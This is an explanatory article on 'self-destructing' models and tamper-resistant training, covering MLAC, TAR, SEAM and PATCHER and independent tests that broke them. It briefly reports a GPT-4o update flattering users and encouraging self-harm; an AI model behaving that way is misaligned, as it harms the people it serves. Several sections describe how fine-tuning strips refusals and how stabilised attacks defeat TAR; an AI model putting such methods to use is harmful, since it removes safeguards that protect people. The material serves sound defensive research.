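# Self-destructing models: training foundation models to resist harmful fine-tuning

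## Released model weights and the idea of blocking harmful tasks

A self-destructing model is an AI model that its developer has trained, before release, to be hard to adapt to a particular harmful task. Ideally, someone who downloads the model and tries to teach it that task does no better than if they had started from scratch. The model should still work for ordinary purposes and, despite the name, does not delete itself. Five researchers at Stanford University, Peter Henderson, Eric Mitchell, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Chelsea Finn, proposed the idea in 2022 and published a fuller version in 2023. They tried one training method on a very small language model. Other researchers have since applied the idea to large language models, usually under the name of tamper resistance (how well a safeguard survives changes to the model), but independent testers have removed most of the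 protection these researchers claimed.

### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers that the arithmetic uses. A large language model has billions of them. A developer trains the network by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the error, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can run the model and train it further.

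Developers do most of the work of building a model in pre-training, an expensive stage in which the network learns general patterns from an enormous body of data. The result is called a foundation model because people build many different applications on it. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while a fine-tuning run can cost less than a cup of coffee.

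Fine-tuning takes little data and computation because it reuses what the model learned in pre-training. Suppose someone wants to sort customer complaints by urgency. A pretrained language model has internal features that track vocabulary, topic and tone, so a few dozen labelled complaints may be enough to pick out the features that matter. A network with random weights would also have to learn English from those complaints.

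Starting from a released model saves as much on a harmful task as on a benign one. *Self-Destructing Models* (Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the proposal, gave the examples of a government adapting a language model to identify dissidents and someone using a drug discovery system to design neurotoxins. Harmful fine-tuning includes both fine-tuning like this, which gives a model a harmful ability, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards so that abilities it already has become available.

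This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call them open source, though the developer has usually withheld the training code and data, and the licence may restrict use. Open weights benefit researchers without a large budget, who can study a strong model and look for its flaws, and organisations such as hospitals and law firms, which can run one on their own machines without sending confidential data elsewhere. But open-weight models are no longer weak. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the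 capability.

### Why ordinary safeguards fail once the weights are public

Companies that keep their weights private rely heavily on filters, separate programs that check what the user types or what the model produces and block anything dangerous. Filters work because requests have to pass through the company's servers. Someone who has downloaded the model can run it on their own computer without the filter, so a filter published alongside the weights may be useful to honest users but won't stop anyone who wants to avoid it.

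In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which a harmful request gets a polite refusal, until it declines such requests in general. This changes how the model responds but largely leaves its earlier capabilities in place. Even though the refusals are inside the model, a modest amount of further training can remove them, because adding them took only a modest amount.

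Henderson described an experiment by researchers at Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023). They fine-tuned two models with refusal training, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, on harmful examples. Ten examples were enough to override many of the safeguards, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the altered model would then answer nearly any harmful request. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular dataset with no harmful purpose, made the models somewhat less safe.

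OpenAI never released the weights of one of those two models, gpt-3.5-turbo, and only let customers submit data for fine-tuning. Henderson concluded that a closed model with such a service has a risk profile closer to that of an open one. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but OpenAI can still screen the data that customers submit or withdraw the service, whereas a developer can do neither once others have downloaded a model's weights.

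The models in that experiment are old now, but the problem remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Henderson co-authored, points to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It also reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The survey argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them onerous.

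A developer also cannot recall model weights after releasing them. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was flattering users and encouraging self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to the same survey. Hosting sites can remove a model to keep it from casual users, but this does not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

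### The existing tools and their weaknesses

The Stanford group first presented self-destructing models at a workshop on pre-training at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in a paper that gave existing policy tools only a few sentences. A preprint followed in November 2022, and the group revised it in August 2023 for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In the revised version of *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) added a review of how governments and developers try to keep released models from doing harm. They considered export controls, restricted access, licences, and technical measures such as filters and safety training, and found a weakness in each.

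Export controls limit the flow of chips, software and expertise to particular countries. They may slow down a state that wants to train its own model, but they do much less to prevent misuse of a model that already exists, because its weights can be downloaded across borders as easily as any other file. They also do not restrict people who misuse a model within the exporting country.

Restricted access means that the developer either keeps the weights and lets people send requests to the model, or gives the weights only to people it has vetted. The restriction also shuts out legitimate users who would have examined the model or built something useful on it. If the developer does share the weights, the restriction lasts only until a vetted user passes on a copy.

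The paper's example is Llama, a large language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and offered for download to approved researchers. Within days, the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to a letter to Meta from US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023). Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*, reported that it had leaked to the message board 4chan and that anyone could now download it and tamper with it. The senators complained that Llama had few other safeguards once the access restriction failed. For example, it wrote a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, a request ChatGPT would decline.

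A licence can forbid harmful uses and give the developer grounds to sue. That deters a company with a reputation and assets, but probably not an anonymous fraudster, whom the developer would first have to find. Filters and safety training do not depend on the user's good will, but, as already described, the user can delete the filter and fine-tune away the training.

All of these barriers except safety training are outside the weights, and safety training is easy to remove. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues concluded that, in addition to the other tools, the weights need their own last layer of defence, one that still works when an adversary has the file and can change it freely. If a leaked model is hard to misuse, a leak does less damage, and a developer who can count on that has less reason to keep the model closed.

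### Task blocking

The paper calls this last layer task blocking, which means training a model to be hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task while keeping it useful for desired tasks. A model trained this way is a self-destructing model.

In their definition, the adversary has the released weights and wants the highest possible score on the harmful task. The adversary tries a set of adaptation procedures and keeps whichever works best. The set may include ordinary fine-tuning with many different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or the number of steps. It can also include more advanced kinds of adaptation, which the paper leaves to future work. The size of the set loosely represents the adversary's budget. The defender has to act before the weights are released, because afterwards the adversary can keep trying procedures until the money runs out and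 the defender can't change anything.

For a baseline the authors use a network of the same design with random weights, one that has learned nothing. The defender succeeds if the adversary, after picking the best procedure, gains nothing over that baseline. The 2022 paper turns this into two measures of cost. The first concerns data, and supposes that the adversary has only *n* examples of the harmful task and would find it expensive to collect more:

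E_data(n) = (best harmful-task score from the released weights, with n examples) − (best harmful-task score from random weights, with n examples)

The goal is a value of zero or less. Both terms use the best score across all the procedures in the set, so a defence that spoils fine-tuning at one learning rate but not at another does not improve the value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adversary has 20 labelled examples of a harmful task. The best procedure reaches 80% accuracy on the task when it starts from an ordinary pretrained model and 60% when it starts from random weights, so the pretrained weights give the adversary an advantage of 20 percentage points. If the developer had instead released a blocked model from which the best procedure reached only 61%, the advantage would have been 1 point. This falls slightly short of the ideal, but the adversary would have done almost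 as well starting from random weights.

Pushing the value well below zero would add little, because an adversary who finds that the released weights are worse than random ones can discard them and train the same network from random weights. Zero is in effect the best the defender can achieve on this measure. For the same reason, blocking cannot make a task harder than it is for an untrained network, so it offers almost no protection when such a network can easily learn the task from a handful of examples.

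The paper averages the measure over several dataset sizes to get a single figure. This is convenient, but an average near zero could hide a real advantage at one size, so it is safer to look at the separate values.

The problem is difficult because a self-destructing model must still perform its intended tasks about as well as an ordinary model. Without this requirement, a developer could get a perfect score on the data measure by releasing random weights, which would be useless to everyone. Ideally, the model should also be as easy to fine-tune for new harmless tasks as an ordinary one, since that is much of the reason for releasing weights. The 2022 paper states this second aim in a footnote and leaves it for later.

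The other measure concerns compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. If the adversary has plenty of data, even a network with random weights may eventually learn the harmful task, but a pretrained model gets there sooner. The authors define the measure as the compute an adversary saves in reaching a target score by starting from the released weights instead of random ones. Compute can be counted in several units, including arithmetic operations, training steps and elapsed time. An ideal self-destructing model saves the adversary no compute on the harmful task but keeps the usual saving on desired tasks. The authors did not test this measure, as their experiment deals only with data. For large language models that is a considerable gap, because most of what an adversary gets from a free download is the compute someone else used for pre-training.

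Self-destructing models require the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. The proposed training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the adversary's fine-tuning before the model is released, and it needs examples of the task to do so. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) describes the work as a proof of concept for a designated harmful task. The MLAC paper leaves the choice of tasks to the model's creator and compares it to red teaming, in which a defender plays the attacker to find weaknesses first. For some harms, collecting the data is itself a problem. A developer who wants to block the design of nerve agents, for example, has to assemble a dataset about nerve agents. The definition of a self-destructing model also doesn't cover harms that the developer did not think of, so an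 adversary pursuing one of those may still get the full benefit of the pretrained weights.

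## The 2023 algorithm and its experiment

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) combines two older techniques. Meta-learning trains a model so that it will be easy to train further. Adversarial censoring trains a network to hide a piece of information from a second network. MLAC uses the meta-learning procedure for the purpose of censoring, searching for weights that are hard to fine-tune for one harmful task.

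### Weights that are easy to fine-tune

The meta-learning part comes from MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Chelsea Finn later co-wrote the self-destructing models paper. MAML finds starting weights that a few steps of fine-tuning will turn into a good model for any task in some family, whereas ordinary training finds weights that already do a task well.

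It does this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the program copies the current starting weights, picks a task and fine-tunes the copy on a handful of examples. In the outer loop, it tests the copy on fresh examples and works out how a small change to the starting weights would have improved the result. It then makes that change and discards the copy. With one inner step and one task, the two updates are:

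inner loop: θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

outer loop: θ ← θ − β ∇L(θ′)

θ stands for the starting weights, θ′ for the fine-tuned copy, L for the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), and α and β for the learning rates. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. In the outer loop, the gradient measures how the copy's loss changes with the original θ.

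Finn and colleagues demonstrated the method on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and shift, and the network had to reconstruct it from a few points. A network pre-trained on many waves in the ordinary way did badly, because the correct output for the same input differs from wave to wave. The MAML network could fit a new wave from five points. Although they had trained it to do well after one step of fine-tuning, it kept improving with more steps.

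The outer loop has to differentiate through the fine-tuning run, which requires a gradient of a gradient. The program must keep track of every inner step to do this exactly, so long inner loops take a lot of memory and compute.

### Hiding information from an adversary

In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) wanted to make automated decisions fair and to remove private details from images. They trained one network to turn each input into a representation, a list of numbers that later stages use in place of the input. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender from that representation. They trained the two against each other until, ideally, the representation was still useful but the adversary's predictions were no better than chance.

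However, the first network only has to defeat the adversary it trained with. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, censored a tweet classifier to hide whether each tweet was in African-American or standard American English, their proxy for the writer's race. At one point in training, the adversary was right 49% of the time, which is about chance. They then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished representations, and it scored 56%. On tweets that had played no part in the censoring, the figure was 59.7%.

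That new classifier could not alter the network that produced the representations, but someone with a model's weights can, which gives them more ways to recover the information. MLAC therefore has the simulated adversary fine-tune the whole network, then tests whether the censoring has worked.

### One step of MLAC training

The algorithm treats the model as a shared body with small output layers, or heads, on top. The body turns text into a representation, and each head turns the representation into an answer for one task. The developer supplies labelled data for a desired task and a harmful one. As *Self-Destructing Models* sets it out, each training step then goes as follows:

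1. The program picks a fine-tuning procedure from a set that stands in for the real adversary's options. The authors kept this set narrow: ordinary fine-tuning with close to the best settings, using for example Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.
2. It copies the body, attaches an adversarial head for the harmful task, and fine-tunes both on harmful data for K steps. This is the inner loop.
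3. After each of the K steps, it measures the copy's loss on a separate batch of harmful data.
4. It measures the desired-task loss of the original body, without any fine-tuning. It then updates the body to lower this loss and to raise the average harmful loss from the previous stage.
5. It updates the adversarial head's starting weights and the inner loop's learning rate to lower the harmful loss. It also updates the desired-task head to lower the desired loss.

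In the fourth stage, the body's weights θ move to reduce this quantity:

L_desired(θ) − [L_harmful(θ₁) + … + L_harmful(θ_K)] / K

where θ₁ to θ_K are the weights after each step of the simulated attack. The minus sign reverses MAML's aim for the harmful task. Without the first term, the easiest way to reduce the total would be to wreck the network, which would block the desired task as well.

The last stage keeps the simulated adversary competent by updating its head and learning rate. If these stayed fixed, the body could learn to resist one badly chosen attack but remain vulnerable to a better one.

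### Calibration

Training a model to have a high loss on the harmful task can leave the information needed for that task in the model. Suppose the task has two possible labels and the model puts 99% probability on the wrong one every time. Its log loss is about 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each label 50%. But an adversary who notices the pattern can get every answer right by swapping the labels.

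To prevent this, the algorithm adds a calibration step before measuring the harmful loss. It finds the linear adjustment of the model's two output scores, with every coefficient between −1 and 1, that makes the true labels most probable. A coefficient of −1 reverses a score, so the adjustment undoes any swap. The loss in the example falls to 0.01 or less, and the body can no longer raise it by reversing its answers.

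Calibration also caps the harmful loss at 0.69, because setting every coefficient to zero gives both labels a probability of 50%, and the best adjustment can't do worse than that. Training the body can therefore reduce the adversary to guessing, but going further doesn't improve the objective. Large language models choose among many thousands of possible next words, and when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) adapted MLAC to them by negating the ordinary loss, training diverged.

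### An illustration with one parameter

In this example, which is not from the paper, a model has a single weight, x. Its desired loss is x²/2, so the best value for the desired task is 0. Its harmful loss is (x − 2)²/2, so the adversary wants to reach 2. The adversary uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, so each step halves the distance to 2. Starting from an ordinary model at 0, the attack moves x to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75.

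A defender who trains against a single attack step minimises

x²/2 − ((x − 2)/2)²/2

and the minimum is at x = −0.67. The defender has given up a little on the desired task, where the loss is now 0.22 instead of 0, to start further from the adversary's target. After one attack step the harmful loss is 0.89, when it would have been 0.5 from an ordinary model.

If the defender trains against four attack steps and counts only the harmful loss at the end, the best value is x = −0.008, barely different from the ordinary model. Each step halves the distance to the target, so four steps reduce the distance to a sixteenth and the loss to 1/256 of what it was. Moving away from the target therefore achieves almost nothing. If the defender averages the loss over all four steps, as MLAC does, the larger losses at the early steps also count, and the best value is −0.18.

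None of these starting points stops an adversary who is willing to take more steps. Starting from −0.67 instead of 0 delays the attack by less than half a step. To delay it by ten steps, the defender would have to move x to −2,046, where the desired loss is about two million.

The loss curve in this example is a simple bowl, so every downhill path leads to the adversary's target. MLAC can stop a long attack outright only if the loss surface of a real network has poor local optima, which are valleys where small downhill steps get stuck well above the lowest point. MLAC would have to find weights that suit the desired task but from which harmful fine-tuning leads into such a valley. Such weights may well exist in a network with millions of parameters, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee that it will find them, or that a larger learning rate won't carry the adversary out of the valley.

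A defence can also slow the adversary's progress towards a good solution without putting that solution out of reach. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) analyses this for linear models. The condition number is the ratio of the loss surface's largest curvature to its smallest. When it is high, the surface resembles a long, narrow valley. The adversary must take small steps to avoid bouncing between the walls, and so makes little progress along the floor. A one-parameter model can't show this effect because it has only one direction.

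Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that a narrow valley is not enough to make harmful fine-tuning slow. The standard result on condition numbers gives only an upper limit on how long fine-tuning takes, and an attack may finish much sooner if the harmful loss is steep near the released weights. They conclude that the weights should also sit on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat. Their proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which large networks do not have, so for language models it can guide the design of a method but cannot guarantee that the method works. An adversary can also partly compensate for a plateau by taking larger steps.

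### The experiment

To save on computing costs, the Stanford group tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, one of 24 small versions of Google's BERT language model. In *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019), Turc, Chang and colleagues trained these versions for users with little computing power. BERT models turn a passage into a representation that a head can use to classify it, rather than writing text as a chatbot does. BERT-tiny has two layers and 4.4 million weights, while the standard BERT has 110 million weights and current large language models have billions.

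The experiment used 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues had collected for *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of gender bias in automated recruiting. The desired task was to identify the person's profession and the harmful task was to identify their gender. The Stanford group used the harmful task, which they did not regard as a serious threat in itself, as a stand-in for software that picks out members of a persecuted group, for example by religion or sexual orientation.

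The original biographies made the harmful task too easy for the experiment to work. Words like "she" and "his" revealed the answer, and a network with random weights could reach over 90% accuracy after training on 10 examples. That left almost nothing for the method to block, so the group replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

Subtler clues to gender remained. De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted first names as well as pronouns from their biographies, and their classifiers still identified gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of men and women. Words such as "husband" and "mother" were among the most informative. A pretrained model can learn to use such clues from less data than an untrained one, and MLAC had to remove this advantage.

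Both tasks use the same biographies and differ only in their labels. In the linear models of *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, the curvature depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so a defender could not slow learning on one of these tasks without slowing it on the other. If MLAC works here, it must work through a different mechanism.

The group ran 50,000 steps of MLAC training and then attacked the resulting model. Each adversary had between 20 and 200 labelled biographies and 50 attempts at fine-tuning. An automatic search set the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps (up to 1,000) and which layers to leave unchanged. The group repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and biographies.

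They let the adversary choose its settings using the full evaluation set, which contained far more labelled data than it had for training. They say this heavily favours the adversary. It does raise the adversary's scores above what they would be in practice, but the untrained network they compared with MLAC had the same help, so it doesn't necessarily widen the gap between the two.

### Results

The blocked model gave the adversary almost no advantage, since its accuracy at predicting gender after fine-tuning was nearly identical to that of a network with random weights at every dataset size. It therefore met the definition of a self-destructing model with respect to the amount of data an adversary needs.

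Adversarial censoring had no visible effect. The group included it because it is equivalent to MLAC with no inner-loop steps and no calibration. Its failure is consistent with Elazar and Goldberg's result, and is good evidence that MLAC's protection came from simulating the fine-tuning, not just from training against an adversary.

The group also compared inner loops of 0, 4 and 16 steps. Sixteen steps were enough to bring the adversary close to the random baseline, even though the real attack could run for up to 1,000. In the one-parameter example, any advantage from the starting point would have vanished long before step 1,000. This suggests that fine-tuning from the blocked weights got stuck, or at least became very slow, but the group did not examine the loss surface to find out which.

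*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) gave reason to expect a worse result. It found that methods that tune a training process by simulating short runs of it chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small, even when the simulated runs lasted 100 steps. MLAC learns its simulated adversary's learning rate over 16 steps at most, so that adversary could be much weaker than one who plans for a long run. The attackers in the test searched for their own learning rates and still failed, which partly answers this concern, but 50 attempts is few for a model that takes so little compute to train.

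Calibration helped only modestly, and the group saw its benefit as an average over the different inner-loop lengths. The inner loop mattered far more.

On the desired task, the blocked model identified professions better than a BERT-tiny model fine-tuned on a few examples. The comparison favours MLAC, because the blocked model was trained on labelled professions throughout its 50,000 training steps. The paper acknowledges that this outcome was expected. The experiment was meant only to check that blocking one task need not ruin the other, and it does show this.

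The adversaries also drew their biographies from the same collection that MLAC had trained on. A real adversary would use other data, such as social media posts or job applications, and the group left open whether the block would work on that data. They also did not test adapters, which are small new layers that an adversary inserts into a network and trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. MLAC had only simulated changes to the existing weights and the head, so its success against those changes is weak evidence that it would block adapters.

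The experiment used one tiny classifier and one pair of tasks, so it could show only that task blocking is possible in at least one case. Henderson, writing for Stanford HAI, called this a "constrained setting" and the research area "extremely nascent". The group also did not test whether anyone could still fine-tune the blocked model for other harmless purposes. MLAC's objective does not reward keeping that ability, so the training may have made the weights hard to adapt to anything new, which would leave the developer releasing a profession classifier rather than a foundation model.

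## Later methods for language models and independent tests of them

A large language model has usually learned something about the harmful task during pre-training, so its developer has to suppress that knowledge and then stop an adversary from restoring it. Most methods since 2023 therefore try to protect an existing safeguard, such as refusal training, instead of blocking the model from learning a new task. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) draws this distinction and returns to something closer to task blocking, studying whether an adversary with fresh data can still teach the released model a chosen capability.

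Researchers also now measure how harmful the protected model becomes after an attack of limited length, instead of comparing the adversary's result with that of a model trained from random weights. That comparison reveals little for language models, because one starting from random weights would learn almost nothing on a fine-tuning budget.

### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues, applies MLAC's two loops to large language models. Its method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), differs from MLAC in four ways.

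TAR first adds a safeguard by training the model to scramble its internal representations of hazardous text. The training pulls the representation of each word or word fragment in that text towards a random vector. This safeguard is easy to remove, so TAR then uses meta-learning to try to make it last.

TAR also uses a cheaper gradient. MLAC's gradient of a gradient would take too much memory in a model with billions of weights. TAR runs the attack, records the total change *d* that it made to the weights, and treats *d* as a constant:

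θ′ = θ + d

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ′)

Here θ stands for the released weights, θ′ for the attacked copy, L for the defender's loss and η for the learning rate. The program takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the released weights.

This shortcut can lead the defender to give up too much performance on the desired task. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, a defender who trained against one attack step settled at x = −0.67, where the desired loss is 0.22. The attack undoes half of any move away from its target, but the shortcut leaves this out and so overestimates the benefit of moving. A defender using it would settle at −2, where the desired loss is 2. Real networks are more complicated, but the shortcut could cause the same problem in them.

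The third change is to the loss. MLAC is designed to raise the adversary's loss, but the TAR developers found that in a language model this disrupted only the first few steps of the attack, with the loss rising sharply and soon becoming low again. They wanted it to stay high and flat throughout, so they trained the model to have high entropy after the attack, meaning that it spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words. Like MLAC's calibrated loss, entropy has a maximum, so training can't raise it indefinitely. For refusals, they used a preference loss, which rewards the attacked model for still rating a refusal above a harmful answer.

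Finally, TAR has a term to preserve ordinary abilities. It combines the usual language-modelling loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal representations of that text.

The developers tested TAR on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights. They made 750 updates, each against a simulated attack of 64 steps. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related expert topics, where guessing scores 25%. The undefended model got 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right. The TAR model got 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With the scrambling alone, the score after attack was 61.6%, so most of the resistance came from simulating attacks during training.

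The protection reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. The version for refusals was much less effective. Attacked models complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% without TAR.

The developers also tested whether users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, which the MLAC experiment had not done. Training on economics texts raised the model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely changed its score on hazardous biology. However, they warn that a user whose data includes some of the blocked material may get a model that performs badly at everything. This would be a problem for biology laboratories in particular.

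### The re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues

Qi, Wei, Henderson and colleagues (2024) tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each defence was claimed to withstand.

RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But their code fed the examples to the model in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the settings they tried, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

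They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, using five random seeds for each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the model's score on the biosecurity questions back up to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was over 60%, not far below the undefended model's score.

An adversary can try several times and keep the best result. If a defence stopped 70% of attacks, to take a hypothetical figure, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The average success rate would be only 30%, which would make the defence look much better.

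The original paper had also averaged its results over different attacks. Of its 28 biosecurity attacks, 20 were variations of the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset. One kind of attack largely broke TAR even in the developers' own tests, but only two of the 28 attacks were of that kind, so they hardly affected the average.

Qi and colleagues then investigated why TAR stopped some attacks. In the first few steps of a failed attack, the gradients were enormous and the loss jumped. They suspected that the resulting oversized weight changes broke the model before it could relearn anything. They then designed an attack that avoided this instability. Its loss fell smoothly towards zero, and it recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time.

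So TAR had put an obstacle at the start of fine-tuning, with an easy path beyond it, rather than leading the adversary into a dead end on the loss surface. A similar obstacle may have protected the blocked BERT-tiny, though that is perhaps less likely, because the adversaries there searched automatically for settings that worked.

The TAR model also still contained the hazardous knowledge, since fine-tuning it on text that should have contained none of that knowledge restored much of the score. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the same problem in unlearning methods more generally, which tend to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

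The TAR model was also more damaged than its general knowledge score suggested. Even before any attack, the defence had reduced its accuracy from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. The general knowledge test is multiple-choice, so a model only has to pick a letter. The maths and programming tests require written answers, and the TAR model often wrote nonsense, even in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original model did, perhaps because the new training had eroded its refusals.

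Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the discrepancy to an error in their own tests. The software had overridden the random seeds they chose, so the test attacks presented the data in orders already used to train the defence. After they fixed this, the protection held consistently for 500 steps of fine-tuning but varied from run to run at 1,000. The first version of the paper, which included attacks of up to 5,000 steps, claimed resistance to thousands of steps, and the later version claims hundreds. The new attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so they do not directly refute the lower figure. But a self-destructing model was supposed to make harmful fine-tuning take as much work as pre-training, and a few hundred steps is a tiny fraction of that.

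Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. They want developers to state exactly what a defence can withstand, and they compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts, and a buyer can plan around those limits.

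### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

TAR is meant to keep the adversary from learning the harmful task. SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) propose in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, lets the adversary make progress but is designed so that this progress ruins the model. SEAM therefore fits the name "self-destructing" better than the original proposal did.

It works by comparing two gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign ones. An adversary who takes a small fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η g_h, and the benign loss changes by about

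−η (g_h · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this is negative, and the model gets better at both tasks. If they point in opposite directions, it is positive, and every step towards the harmful task makes the model worse at ordinary ones. SEAM trains the weights so that the gradients oppose each other. Doing this exactly would again require computing a gradient of a gradient, so SEAM estimates it from how each gradient changes when the weights are shifted slightly.

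The method's training objective has two other terms. One raises the loss on harmful examples, so that the adversary needs more fine-tuning steps, which do more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps it from collapsing during the defensive training.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B. SEAM barely affected the model before an attack. The model's average score on four general benchmarks was 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for the original, and it could still learn harmless tasks about as well. Under weak attacks it remained mostly harmless. Under the strongest, its general score fell below 30%, which on some of the benchmarks is close to guessing. Without the term that opposes the gradients, attacks left the model's general abilities almost intact, so that term seems to cause the collapse.

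The SEAM paper counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% while its general score is above 30%, and reports that none of the attacks in its main comparison achieved this. In a separate experiment, SEAM was trained on half of the categories of harm in the dataset and attacked with examples from the others. The mildest attack gave a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, so the model narrowly counted as compromised. SEAM still helped, since the same attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 27.1%.

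Making the model collapse is also a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because an adversary who ruins a copy can go back to the downloaded file and try something else. The defence therefore depends on whether any attack can teach the harmful task without triggering the collapse. Wang and colleagues tried a few attacks adapted to their defence and report that it held. They did not test very large models, and they leave to future work attacks designed to learn a harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities. Protection against fine-tuning also may not stop misuse that involves no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found this with several protected models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard.

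### PATCHER: longer simulated attacks

In both the MLAC and TAR experiments, simulating longer attacks during training gave better protection. TAR stopped at 64 steps largely because it simulates a new attack for every update to the model, which takes a lot of computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that avoids most of this computation by using each simulated attack many times.

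PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to reduce

½ L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe responses to harmful requests. The first half of the formula trains the model to respond safely even after someone has shifted its weights by δ, and the second half trains it to do so as released. The program then simulates a new attack on the updated model and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in all. That comes to 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 updates, whereas TAR's biosecurity training took 48,000 attack steps for 750 updates.

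Reusing δ introduces an error because the model has changed since the simulated attack. The paper's analysis suggests that this error matters less than the error from simulating too short an attack. For small learning rates, the estimated error from a short simulation grows in proportion to the learning rate, while the extra error from reuse grows with its square. The analysis assumes a smooth loss surface and a simulated adversary with the same data and learning rate as the real one.

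The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers attacked it with fine-tuning runs several times longer than the simulated ones, then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer. When the attack changed all of the model's weights and used harmful examples from the same collection that PATCHER had trained on, the success rate was 18.2%, compared with 56.0% for a model that had only had ordinary safety training.

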